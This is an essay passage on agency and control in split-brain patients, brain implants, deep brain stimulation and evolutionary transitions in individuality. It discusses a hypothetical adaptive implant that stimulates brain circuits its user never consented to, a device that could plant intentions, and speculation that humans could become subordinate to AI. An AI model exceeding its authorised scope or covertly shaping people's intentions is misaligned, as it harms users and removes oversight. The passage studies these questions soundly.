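In a passage quoted in a University of Notre Dame handout, Nagel described a test that looks like a conflict of goals. The word "pencil" reaches one half of the patient's brain and "toothbrush" reaches the other, and the patient feels behind a screen for the correct object with both hands. The right hand finds the pencil and throws it aside, although the left hand is searching for it. The left hand likewise throws aside the toothbrush, which the right hand is searching for.

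The hands interfere with each other, but both halves of the brain are following the same instruction, which is to find the object whose name appeared. They differ only about which name that was. If the researcher displayed both words long enough for the patient to look around, each half would know about both objects and the disagreement should end. A disagreement that ends when information is shared comes from a failure of communication, whereas a conflict of goals would remain, as it does when the person and the device both register that the level is 8 but have different target levels.

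The same goes for TJ's four correct answers in 30. On each trial, one half of the brain knew which finger the experimenter had touched and the half that had to answer didn't, but nothing suggests they wanted different answers.

### Hands that work against each other

Alien hand syndrome is a better place to look for rival goals. In 1908 the neurologist Kurt Goldstein described a woman whose left hand once grabbed her throat. She could pull it away only with great effort. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2025) collects 72 cases published since 2010. The list seems to include at least three patients twice, one of them under two different types of the syndrome, so the total is approximate. Most cases follow a stroke or another brain disease, though the syndrome can also appear temporarily after a callosotomy.

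Doctors distinguish three forms, which can overlap:

- Frontal: the hand, usually the right in right-handed people, gropes for objects, grasps them and can't let go. The damage is typically on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.
- Callosal: the left hand of a right-handed person interferes with what the right hand is doing. The damage is to the corpus callosum.
- Posterior: the arm drifts upwards or moves abruptly, and it may feel foreign. The damage is usually towards the back of the brain, in the parietal lobe or nearby.

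The callosal form produces the most striking conflicts. When a 39-year-old man tried to drink, his left hand pushed the cup away. He called the hand "evil" but knew it was his. A 58-year-old woman opened cupboards with her right hand and closed them with her left. A 15-year-old girl's left hand shut doors she was trying to open, and she coped by walking away.

The frontal form looks more like a failure to suppress habitual movements. On the usual account, seeing or touching a familiar object prepares the movements for using it, and the frontal lobes normally hold those movements back. A 72-year-old woman in the review kept putting food into her mouth when it was already full, which served no obvious purpose. The hand of Goldstein's patient may have closed on whatever it touched, without any goal of strangling her. *Good Prognosis of Mixed Alien Hand Syndrome by Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercise*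 describes a woman with both patterns. Her right hand couldn't let go of a comb, and her left hand came into conflict with her right when she combed her hair or ate. Compulsive grasping and conflict between the hands are therefore distinct problems that can occur in the same person.

It is harder to say what the left hand is doing when it closes a cupboard. It could be pursuing a closed cupboard, reversing whatever the right hand does, or responding automatically to an open door. These explanations make different predictions:

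| What the left hand is doing | Right hand closes an open cupboard | Someone else opens the cupboard | Right hand opens it and a box blocks the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a closed cupboard | Leaves it closed | Closes it | Moves the box, then closes the door |
| Reversing the right hand | Opens it | Does nothing | Keeps pushing the door |
| Responding to an open door | Leaves it closed | Closes it | Keeps pushing the door |

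The case reports are too brief to fill in such a table for any patient, but the details they give favour reversal. *Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis* defines the callosal pattern as involuntary movements of the left hand that oppose the actions of the right. If the left hand closed every cupboard the right hand opened, and opened every cupboard the right hand closed, it would have no stable preference for open or closed cupboards.

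A fourth possibility is that both movements come from the patient's own wishes. Someone reaching for a drink may also partly want to get up and leave. Normally the brain carries out one plan and suppresses the other, but when the connection is damaged, it may carry out both. The hands would then really be pursuing different goals, but no second agent would have supplied either one.

### What the four tests find

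The test of who sets the objective barely distinguishes the two halves in most split-brain experiments, because the researcher gives one instruction to the whole patient. It also fails for the man with the cup, because he had decided to drink but nobody knows whether his left hand had any objective.

The veto test gives a clearer answer. The man could drink only if his left hand stayed out of the way, so whatever moved that hand could stop him. It could do so without having a goal, just as a flat battery can stop an implant. Some patients can also keep the hand from interfering, for example by clamping it under a thigh.

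On the explanation test, what the right half saw predicts the left hand's choices far better than the patient's spoken reasons do. But this mostly shows which half of the brain had the information. The word "Texas" explains why Joe drew a hat, but not what either half of his brain preferred. Asking him whether the drawing felt like his own wouldn't help either, because a feeling of authorship can be mistaken.

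These studies come closest to running the conflict test, but they don't quite run it. JW's two hemispheres were given different words and shared one drawing hand, but he could draw both a fire and a dog on the same page, so the words didn't force a choice. A real test would show both hemispheres the same two pictures, so that neither lacked information, and privately reward each for choosing a different one. Both hands would move a single cursor. If the cursor went to the picture that earned the right hemisphere its reward, and switched to the other picture when the researchers swapped the rewards, then the right hemisphere would govern the cursor, whatever reason the patient gave for the choice.

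## Felt and actual control in people with brain implants

The split-brain patient was wrong about why he had chosen the shovel, and people can also be wrong about whether an action was theirs. Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an action the sense of agency. Brain implants let researchers compare this feeling with actual control, because a machine translates the person's command into movement and researchers can change what the machine does.

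### How the feeling arises

According to the comparator model, an influential theory, the brain predicts what an intended action will look and feel like and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. If the two match, people feel that they acted. Someone who tries to open a hand feels that they opened it if it opens, but not if it closes. Because the comparison covers only the result, a machine that opened the hand at the right moment without reading the person's command would produce the same match. The model therefore implies that people can feel that they caused movements they didn't cause.

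Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, describe two ways to measure the feeling of control. Researchers can ask people whether they felt in control, or ask them to estimate the delay between their input and its effect. People tend to underestimate the delay when they caused the effect, which psychologists call intentional binding.

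### When a hand does the opposite

Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of agency for intracortical brain-machine interfaces*, worked with a man whose spinal cord injury had left him unable to move his hands. An implant with 96 electrodes recorded activity in his motor cortex. Software identified which of four movements he was attempting, such as opening or closing his hand, and electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles produced it. In one experiment, a virtual hand on a screen covered his real one, and the researchers could make either hand do what he was attempting or the opposite. In each of 448 trials, they asked him whether he had generated the movement.

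| Virtual hand he saw | Real hand he felt | Trials in which he said yes |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | As intended | 100% |
| Opposite | As intended | 69% |
| As intended | Opposite | 52% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 8% |

If all four kinds of trial were equally common, we could use his answers to guess whether his real hand had obeyed him. A yes would be right about 93 per cent of the time when both hands did the same thing, but only 57 per cent of the time when they did different things. But the question didn't specify which hand, so some of his answers in the third row may have been about the virtual hand, which had obeyed.

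The last row shows that a person can influence a movement without getting the one he wants. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* that the system produced either the movement it had decoded or the opposite one. The man's command therefore still determined what the hand did, and he could have made any of the movements if he had known when the system was reversed. But the trials came in random order, so he couldn't know. He was right not to feel in control when the hand did the opposite of what he intended.

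Serino and colleagues also found that the decoder was more accurate when the man's muscles made the movement he intended. When they made the opposite movement, activity in his motor cortex came to resemble the movement the stimulator produced more than the one he was attempting. In a system that keeps decoding as it moves, a wrong movement could therefore start to look intended, and an observer who relied on the decoder to find out what the man wanted would be misled.

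All of this comes from one man who had used the implant for two years. He may have learned to recognise each movement by how the stimulation felt on his skin.

Bertoni and colleagues reexamined the 210 trials in which the two hands did not match, to find out why the same combination sometimes felt like his own action and sometimes didn't. His answers depended partly on a rhythm of about eight cycles a second in his motor cortex, specifically the point it had reached in its cycle about a quarter of a second before the hand moved. The strength of the rhythm made no clear difference.

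In another experiment, the man watched a rotating clock and reported its position when his hand moved. He typically placed movements he had commanded about 498 milliseconds too early, and movements the stimulator made at random about 384 milliseconds too early. The commanded movements he placed earliest tended to follow a point in the rhythm similar to the one that preceded the movements he had claimed before. Scalp recordings from healthy volunteers also linked rhythms before a movement to their ratings of control.

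The feeling of authorship therefore seems to depend partly on the state of the brain before there is any result to compare. Two trials could feel different even though the system did the same thing in both. This evidence is only a correlation, and the rhythm might reflect a difference in how the man attempted the movement. Altering the rhythm and asking him again would be a stronger test.

### Better performance with less felt control

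Collier and colleagues studied the same kind of weighted blend as in the running example. Twenty-four people from the general population used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a small can. The robot's own command was always to go straight to the can. Participants then rated statements about their control, such as that the arm had moved as if it was obeying their will.

As the robot's weight rose, the paths became shorter and the ratings fell. Across 120 trials, ratings correlated with path length at 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control on longer, less efficient paths. The robot's weight probably explains much of this, since it affected both. In some trials with a high weight, the path was nearly ideal and the rating was above neutral, so good help doesn't always feel like a loss of control.

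Even when the robot had all the weight, the arm moved only while the participant used the joystick, which also set its speed. Everyone could stop the arm by letting go, but their ratings of felt control still fell, presumably because they were judging the arm's direction, which the robot had taken over.

Collier and colleagues suggest estimating felt control during a task from the angle between the direction a person commands and the direction the arm takes. This follows naturally from the comparator model, but it would be a poor measure of who governs, because the angle would also shrink if people learned to push the joystick wherever the robot was going.

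In a second stage, participants could set the robot's weight with a dial. The average setting was near 0.5 in 54 per cent of trials, but the dial started there, and in two thirds of trials participants didn't move it during the task. Their choice to give the robot nearly all the weight in about a fifth of trials is more informative. Someone who does this no longer controls the arm's direction but still decides how much control the robot has, as long as the dial keeps working.

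Other people prefer to do the work themselves. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries in which full automation took less effort but manual control left users more satisfied. They also cite studies in which automation increased felt control. In one, people credited themselves with an improvement that came from automatic assistance, even though they knew they were being helped. Users of the AI copilot for cursor control might do the same, so asking them whether they felt in control of the cursor wouldn't replace a conflict test.

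### Deep brain stimulation and estrangement

A person who moves a robot arm has a result in mind, but a patient with a deep brain stimulator usually does not intend any particular pattern of stimulation. If their mood changes, they may have no prediction to compare the change with. Researchers have therefore relied largely on interviews.

In one of the best-known studies, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease in 2006. According to *Becoming more oneself?*, six of them had reflected on having a device in their body, and three had difficulty accepting it. The paper's own interviews were with 18 people who had stimulators for obsessive-compulsive disorder, none of whom felt alienated by the device.

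Patients can accept a brain stimulator and still be changed by it. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, most patients didn't experience the stimulator as alien, and one man called himself a cyborg without distress, but a few patients and relatives described new irritability, euphoria or selfishness. The study had 44 participants, according to the review *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*.

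*Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* summarises a study in which Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease and distinguished two kinds of estrangement. In deteriorative estrangement, people feel that they are getting worse as a person and are powerless to stop it. In restorative estrangement, they feel that an equally involuntary change has made them who they were before the illness. Both groups had the same kind of treatment, so their feelings reflect how they see themselves as well as what the stimulator did. Eran Klein, Sara Goering and colleagues found that some people with stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder had a more basic uncertainty about how much of what they felt was still their own.

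Gilbert later complained that claims about personality change went beyond the evidence. He and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing theoretical literature based on few first-hand studies. The existing measurements conflict. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of tests for such changes, describes one study in which personality traits improved in 35 per cent of patients and worsened in another 35 per cent, and a second study by the same researchers that found no change in these traits.

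It is also hard to know what caused a change. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, a reply to Gilbert and colleagues, stresses that Parkinson's disease and its treatment can both alter mood and personality. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* points out that in obsessive-compulsive disorder, a change in how someone thinks may be the purpose of the treatment. Gilbert's complaint is a reason to doubt that such changes are common, but some individual cases are well documented.

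### Choosing between movement and clarity

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man who received a stimulator for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years later, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help. Adjusting the stimulation restored his judgement but worsened his Parkinson's symptoms so much that he was bedridden. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the disease's progression had left less room to find a better setting.

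A patient with a brain implant could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off and a clear mind, or in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulation on, which made his body work but also made him manic. His doctors considered him competent to decide only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then, and he chose to have it on.

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more authentic when manic. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation rather than on anything he said; he may simply have wanted to move.

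Either way, his clear-minded goals governed the choice of setting but not what he did afterwards, when he was manic. The choice resembles the earlier case in which the person's January goals governed their advance request for a new ideal point. The stimulator's goals did not govern his manic behavior either, because mania was a side effect, not a target. The stimulation gave him new aims without serving anyone else's, as the electromagnetic storm did to Natalie.

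Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose that because stimulation is reversible, doctors could find out what patients really prefer by asking them with the stimulator on and again with it off. This worked for Leentjens's patient because he was competent in only one of the two states. If a patient is competent in both and gives different answers, someone still has to decide which to follow. The answer with the stimulator off isn't automatically more authentic, since the illness can affect it too. Stimulated patients also won't always welcome the comparison, as suggested by the title of a 2021 study of ten people with psychiatric symptoms after stimulation, "Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn me Down".

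### Two agents, one agent or a hybrid

The stimulator that made the Dutch patient manic did not adjust its own settings. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) ask what would change if it did. They imagine a patient, X, whose depression implant learns how to stimulate her brain. She agreed to stimulation that would act on her serotonin system, as her antidepressants had. After several months, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates her reward circuits instead. The episode passes, but X becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself.

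X knew that the device would adapt, but Tesink and colleagues doubt that her consent covered this. They compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst and performs a second operation while the patient is unconscious. They also doubt that the doctor or the designer violated her rights, because neither chose this stimulation. That leaves the device. They assume that only a moral agent can violate a right and that people hold rights over their minds only against others, so the answer depends on how many agents there are:

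| View | Relation between X and the device | Can the device violate her rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | The device acts on her mind as another person might | Yes |
| One agent | The device is part of her agency | No, any more than an unwanted memory can |
| Hybrid | They are separate agents that sometimes act as one | Only when they are acting separately |

Whether X and the device are one agent or two also affects what the doctor may be responsible for. If the device is a separate agent violating X's rights and the doctor knowingly lets it continue, the doctor may be complicit. If X and the device are one agent, there is no wrongdoer for the doctor to be complicit with, though the doctor could still be negligent.

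One weakness of the argument is that its standard for moral agency is too easy to meet. Tesink and colleagues assume that a system qualifies if it acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts. But they also say that a cat that contaminates someone's drinking water, causing delirium, violates no rights because it can't follow moral rules. A cat meets all three conditions, so if it can't violate rights, it is unclear why the implant could. Under a stricter standard, X's complaint would have to be against the people who made, fitted or supervised the device, however many agents there were.

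Makers of brain implants bear more responsibility than Tesink and colleagues suggest. A device that has to stop a seizure can't wait for a doctor's approval, but its makers could limit in advance which circuits it may stimulate, and that limit would cause no delay.

The main support for the one-agent view is that a device may do so much to produce someone's mental states that we can no longer separate its contribution from theirs. If so, it strangely follows that a device could violate the person's rights by interfering occasionally but not by interfering constantly. But being a cause of someone's thoughts, even the main cause, isn't enough to make something part of that person. In the Professor Plum thought experiment, neuroscientists produce all of Plum's mental states without becoming part of him.

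Tesink and colleagues raise a doubt about their own hybrid view. On a standard account, people act together only if they have a joint intention, which requires each to be aware of what the other intends. X can't see how her device reaches its decisions, so she is unlikely to know what it intends. But she doesn't seem to need to see this, because people cooperate without knowing how each other's brains work. X could know the device's target and what it is currently doing if it reported them to her. It is harder for the device to meet the requirement, since a simple controller isn't aware that X intends anything.

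The relational agency that Goering, Brown and Klein describe is less demanding. They argue that people often need others to recognise their intentions and help carry them out, and that an implant could be this kind of helper. Their idea also suggests that X and her device act as one agent when the device helps her do what she intends, and separately when it doesn't. X never intended to become euphoric, so on this view the device was acting separately. But we had to ask whose intentions the device was carrying out before we could say that. The number of agents then depends on who governs, so we can't use it to find out who governs.

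Applying the conflict test does not require counting the agents. X and the device both aimed to prevent the depressive episode, so the outcome served a shared goal. They differed on how to prevent it, and the device's learned rule prevailed.

### Whether governing requires the feeling

Felt authorship can't be necessary for governing. If nobody can change the device's target of 10 in the running example, that target governs the level even though the device feels nothing. The feeling isn't necessary for people either. Tesink and colleagues mention a patient who feels alienated from the implant that helps her move. If she still walks where she intends to, her goals govern where she walks.

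Feeling in control also doesn't guarantee actual control. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients reported wanting to move, and with stronger stimulation they believed they had moved, although their muscles had stayed still.

Tesink and colleagues describe a device that could exploit this gap. It stimulates a person's brain so that she forms an intention to wave, and the intention then moves her arm in the usual way. According to the comparator model, the wave would feel like her own because she does exactly what she intended. If the device had given her an intention to point, pointing would have felt like her own too.

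The feeling of control is more useful when a machine acts after the person has formed an intention. The paralysed man usually noticed when the stimulator made his hand do the opposite of what he wanted. A device that changes the intention itself leaves no mismatch to notice, so X would need a record of the stimulation to find out what the device had done.

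## How separate organisms became one individual

A surgeon could remove X's implant without killing her. The mitochondria that supply most of her cells' energy descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but neither they nor X would survive a separation now. Evolutionary biologists have tried to explain how partnerships like this became single organisms, and their work gives us another way to ask whether a composite agent is one thing or several.

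In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped together events in which separate units became parts of a larger one. Genes that had copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes, microbes merged into complex cells, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. According to a passage quoted in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, things that replicated independently before a transition "can only replicate as parts of a larger unit" afterward. Their list of eight transitions also included the origin of human societies with language. Critics objected that human societies don't fit, because people didn't merge into a larger individual.

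### Relatives and strangers

David Queller divided the transitions into fraternal ones, which join relatives, and egalitarian ones, which join unlike partners. This table is adapted from Queller's slides, *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*:

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Cells in a body | Nucleus and mitochondria in a cell |
| Members | Alike and interchangeable | Unlike |
| First advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
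| Do some members give up reproducing? | Yes | No |
| What controls conflict | Kinship | Dependence on each other |

A skin cell can give up reproducing because the body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Partners of different kinds can't pass on each other's genes, so each has to keep reproducing, and the partnership lasts only if they reproduce together. A person and an implant are also partners of different kinds.

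Kinship doesn't remove every conflict. A cancer cell multiplies at the body's expense, though it usually dies with the body. Some tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils, however, spread from one animal to another, and their cells have become separate lineages that outlive their hosts. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that a new individual can evolve stably only if something limits such conflicts. He accepts that there may have been no such conflicts when genetically identical cells first formed bodies, but thinks insect families had serious ones from the start, for example over who would replace the founding queen.

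One way to control conflict is to stop members from competing for a larger share. Suppose two members produce 10 units of food and split them equally. If one puts effort into grabbing food, the total falls to 9 units, but that member gets 60 per cent of it, or 5.4 units instead of 5. If something fixes the shares at half, the member that grabs gets only 4.5 units, less than if it had not tried. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) argues that members can then do better only by making their group more productive. Chromosomes face a similar restriction, because when the body makes eggs or sperm, each chromosome in a pair normally has an even chance of getting into any one of them, however useful its genes are.

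### What happened to the mitochondria

Well over a billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a single-celled microbe from a different branch of life. Over time, copies of the bacterium's genes entered the host's genome. Once the host's copy of a gene worked and its product could get back to the bacterium, the bacterium could lose its own copy without harm. After it had lost enough essential genes, it could no longer live alone.

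Human mitochondria now have 37 genes, whereas many free-living bacteria have thousands. Only 13 of the 37 carry instructions for proteins, all of which help release energy from food. The other 24 help build those proteins. A mitochondrion needs more than 1,000 kinds of protein, and the genes for nearly all of them are in the cell's nucleus.

Mitochondria still copy their own DNA, but in people and most animals only the mother passes them on. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains that if they came from both parents, the two sets could compete inside the offspring, and harmful mutations could spread.

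Inheritance through one parent creates a different conflict, which is easiest to see in plants. Nuclear genes pass through both pollen and seeds, but in most flowering plants mitochondria pass only through seeds. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if it makes the plant produce more seeds, even though nuclear genes can then no longer pass through its pollen. Many species have evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production. Neither side always prevails. In wild thyme, the share of plants without pollen varies widely between populations.

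Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes the archaeal host as the source of the nucleus, the cell's regulatory centre, and the mitochondrion as subordinate to it. This fits the gene counts, since the nucleus controls how nearly all of a mitochondrion's parts are made. But the host changed too. Complex cells have membranes like those of bacteria, not archaea, and many of their nuclear genes came from bacteria.

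When a gene moves from a mitochondrion to the nucleus, its interests in the conflict over pollen change. It is now passed on through pollen as well as seeds, so it benefits when the plant makes both, regardless of its bacterial ancestry. The nucleus has most of the control, but it now contains genes from both the bacterium and the archaeon. It is therefore more accurate to say that a new individual arose, in which the mitochondria have little control and a few of the old conflicts survive, than to say that the host won.

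### Criteria for a single individual

In 2009 Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed that an organism is a unit whose parts cooperate a lot and conflict very little. Cooperation and conflict need separate scales because strangers who never meet have neither, while members of a society may have plenty of both. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* points out that this definition doesn't depend on how the parts are inherited, so partners that come together afresh each generation could together count as an organism.

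*Contextual organismality* objects that giving a group a single position on these scales treats it as static, although its surroundings can change how well its parts cooperate. How well an implant and its user work together could change in the same way. X's device, for example, worked well for months and then made her euphoric.

Richard Michod proposed a different sign of a transition, in which the group's fitness separates from that of its cells. Fitness, roughly, is success in surviving and reproducing. In simple form, his model multiplies a group's average contribution to survival by its average contribution to reproduction. Suppose a cell that does both jobs contributes 0.4 to each:

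| Group of two cells | Fitness of each cell, calculated alone | Fitness of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Both cells do both jobs | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| One only survives, the other only reproduces | 1 × 0 = 0 and 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Specialising raises the group's fitness while each cell's falls to zero. In general, the gap between the group's fitness and the average cell's is:

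group fitness − average cell fitness = −covariance(survival, reproduction)

The covariance is negative when cells that are good at one job are bad at the other, so the gap grows as the cells specialise.

In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) object that cell fitness and group fitness never really separate. If every group has two cells and the number of groups doubles, the number of cells doubles too. Cells and groups have the same fitness when both are measured over the same period in a population with a stable mix of group sizes. The zeros in the table are the fitness the specialists would have on their own, not their actual fitness. This is a good objection to the claim that the cells sacrifice their fitness to the group, but the zeros are still useful because they show how much a cell would lose by leaving.

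### Information that lasts

Both proposals start from cooperation or reproduction. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted a measure that could also pick out individuals that don't replicate. They treat an individual as something that carries information about itself from the past into the future. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. They define three quantities:

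organismal individuality: A* = I(S next; S now)

colonial individuality: A = I(S next; S now | E now)

environmental determination: nC = I(S next; E now | S now)

I is information in bits and the vertical bar means "once we know", as in the limit on what a regulator can achieve. A* measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. A measures how much the system's present state adds to that prediction once we know the environment, and nC measures how much the environment adds once we know the system's present state.

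Suppose the system and the environment can each be on or off, with equal chances. These are the scores in bits under four rules:

| How the system gets its next state | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own state while the environment changes at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies an environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches state whenever a randomly changing environment is on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

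The third row shows why we can't determine who governs from these scores alone. The environment set the system's state, as a manufacturer might lock a stimulator, yet the system gets the highest score for A*. If the environment had copied the system instead, all three scores would be unchanged, so only an intervention would show which one controls the other.

A* can't determine where an individual ends either, because it never falls when an observer counts more things as part of the system. If a coin lies on a table next to a patient, counting it as part of the patient raises A* by one bit, because the coin will still show the same side tomorrow. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that drawing a precise boundary would require penalizing size. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) develops an alternative that does use interventions. It starts with exact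 copies, which no measure of their contents could distinguish.

### Why fitness is not a goal

Biologists often say that a gene or a mitochondrion has an interest in whatever leaves more copies of it. This is shorthand, and nothing has to represent making copies as a goal or steer towards it. People who use contraception pursue goals that lower their fitness. Two parents who have children only with each other have closely aligned reproductive interests, but they can still disagree about where to live or how to spend money.

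An experiment in Rainey's 2023 paper shows how selection can give a group a function that none of its members aims for. The researchers put two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, into 60 small wells. An equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities that were farthest from yellow and started two new ones from each of the others, using about 100 cells for each. After 35 rounds, the communities were still yellow. In a comparison where they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well.

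The researchers chose yellow as the target, which neither strain was pursuing. Presumably they could have chosen a greener colour and got it, so they governed the colour by the test of who sets the objective. Rainey calls this arrangement ecological scaffolding because outside conditions make groups reproduce and compete before they can do so unaided. In computer models of similar communities, the strains evolved ways of correcting their own ratio that kept working after the scaffold was removed. A target can therefore persist without the people who imposed it, just as a changed ideal point can persist without the device that changed it.

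In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), Michael Levin defines a self by the scale of the goals it can pursue. Its cognitive light cone is the region of space and time that those goals cover. A tick's is small, while a person can work for something that will happen far away or after their death. On this view, cells in a body become part of a larger self when they exchange signals and work towards something bigger than a cell, such as the shape of a limb. A cancer cell goes back to pursuing cell-sized goals. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* distinguishes the reach of an agent's goals from the distance it can physically travel.

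One objection to Levin's view is that a cell repairing a limb may only be following chemical and electrical rules, with no target. Levin's supporters can reply that a goal may be a pattern in behaviour, as Dennett held, but that reply has the problem that different goals can fit the same behaviour. The size of a goal also doesn't show whose goal governs. A person might plan for the next 30 years while an implant's target covers only a few seconds of one brain signal, and the implant could still set the level of that signal.

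### Whether people and AI could become one individual

Rainey thinks that a fraternal transition, in which human societies became something like beehives, is practically impossible, because people would abandon rules that cost them too much. He finds an egalitarian transition between people and AI much easier to imagine. For natural selection to act on pairs of a person and an AI device, it needs three things:

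- The pairs differ from one another.
- These differences affect how many children people have.
- The children's pairs resemble their parents' pairs.

People already differ and have children who resemble them. A device can't have offspring, but people can copy its contents. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and requires parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. Selection would then act on the person and the device together. At first only the device would depend on the person, because people can live without it. Rainey expects the two to grow more dependent on each other until the partnership no longer needs the law.

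Someone might say the same about hammers, which people also inherit and which also affect their lives. Rainey answers that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, so the two could adapt to each other much faster. This makes a close partnership more likely, but learning isn't enough. The children also have to inherit what the device learned. Breeders use a simple formula for how far selection shifts a trait in one generation:

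change = heritability × (average of the parents − average of everyone)

If the pairs that have children score 10 points above average on some trait, and its heritability is 0.5, the next generation's average rises by 5 points. But human generations take decades, and if a manufacturer sends every device the same update each month, differences between the parents' devices will hardly affect the children's. The device's contribution to heritability would then be close to zero. Rainey's law would have to protect inherited software from updates as well as require parents to pass it on. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups might interfere with what parents pass on, but ordinary updates could prevent the transition without any bad intent.

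*Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes two other routes. A central AI system that never reproduces could change which people have children, but it wouldn't produce offspring that combine a person and an AI. AI systems that reproduce could become partners with people, much as bacteria did with their hosts. Companies might also start to reproduce if their routines and knowledge were stored in AI systems that others could copy to set up new companies. These companies might keep the employees who best followed the AI's routines.

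In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the editors of the journal issue that published Rainey's 2023 paper placed it in a line of enquiry they considered more speculative than the others. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt says it remains unclear how people and reproducing AI systems could come under this kind of selection together.

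Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, replies to a 2025 article by Rainey and Michael Hochberg. Shi accepts their framework but argues that a person and an AI could become one unit of selection without becoming one thinker. To become one thinker, they would have to maintain and revise shared representations of events that could guide many kinds of thought and remain answerable to the person's goals. A navigation system can still be an external aid, even if someone may be unable to find their way without it. Shi thinks nobody has yet shown that a person and an AI can be integrated more closely than this. Shi's requirements assume that the person's goals govern, because a pair that shared every representation but ignored those goals would not count as one thinker.

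Rainey leaves open whose goals would govern a composite of people and AI. He warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Under evolutionary theory, the partner that starts a transition won't necessarily control the result.

The running example shows how both outcomes are possible. Suppose the person and the device have become so dependent on each other that separation is worse for each of them than any level from 0 to 10, and that refusing a proposal means separating. Each will then accept whatever the other proposes. The level will be 10 if the device makes the proposals and 4 if the person does, even though the pair is equally inseparable in both cases.
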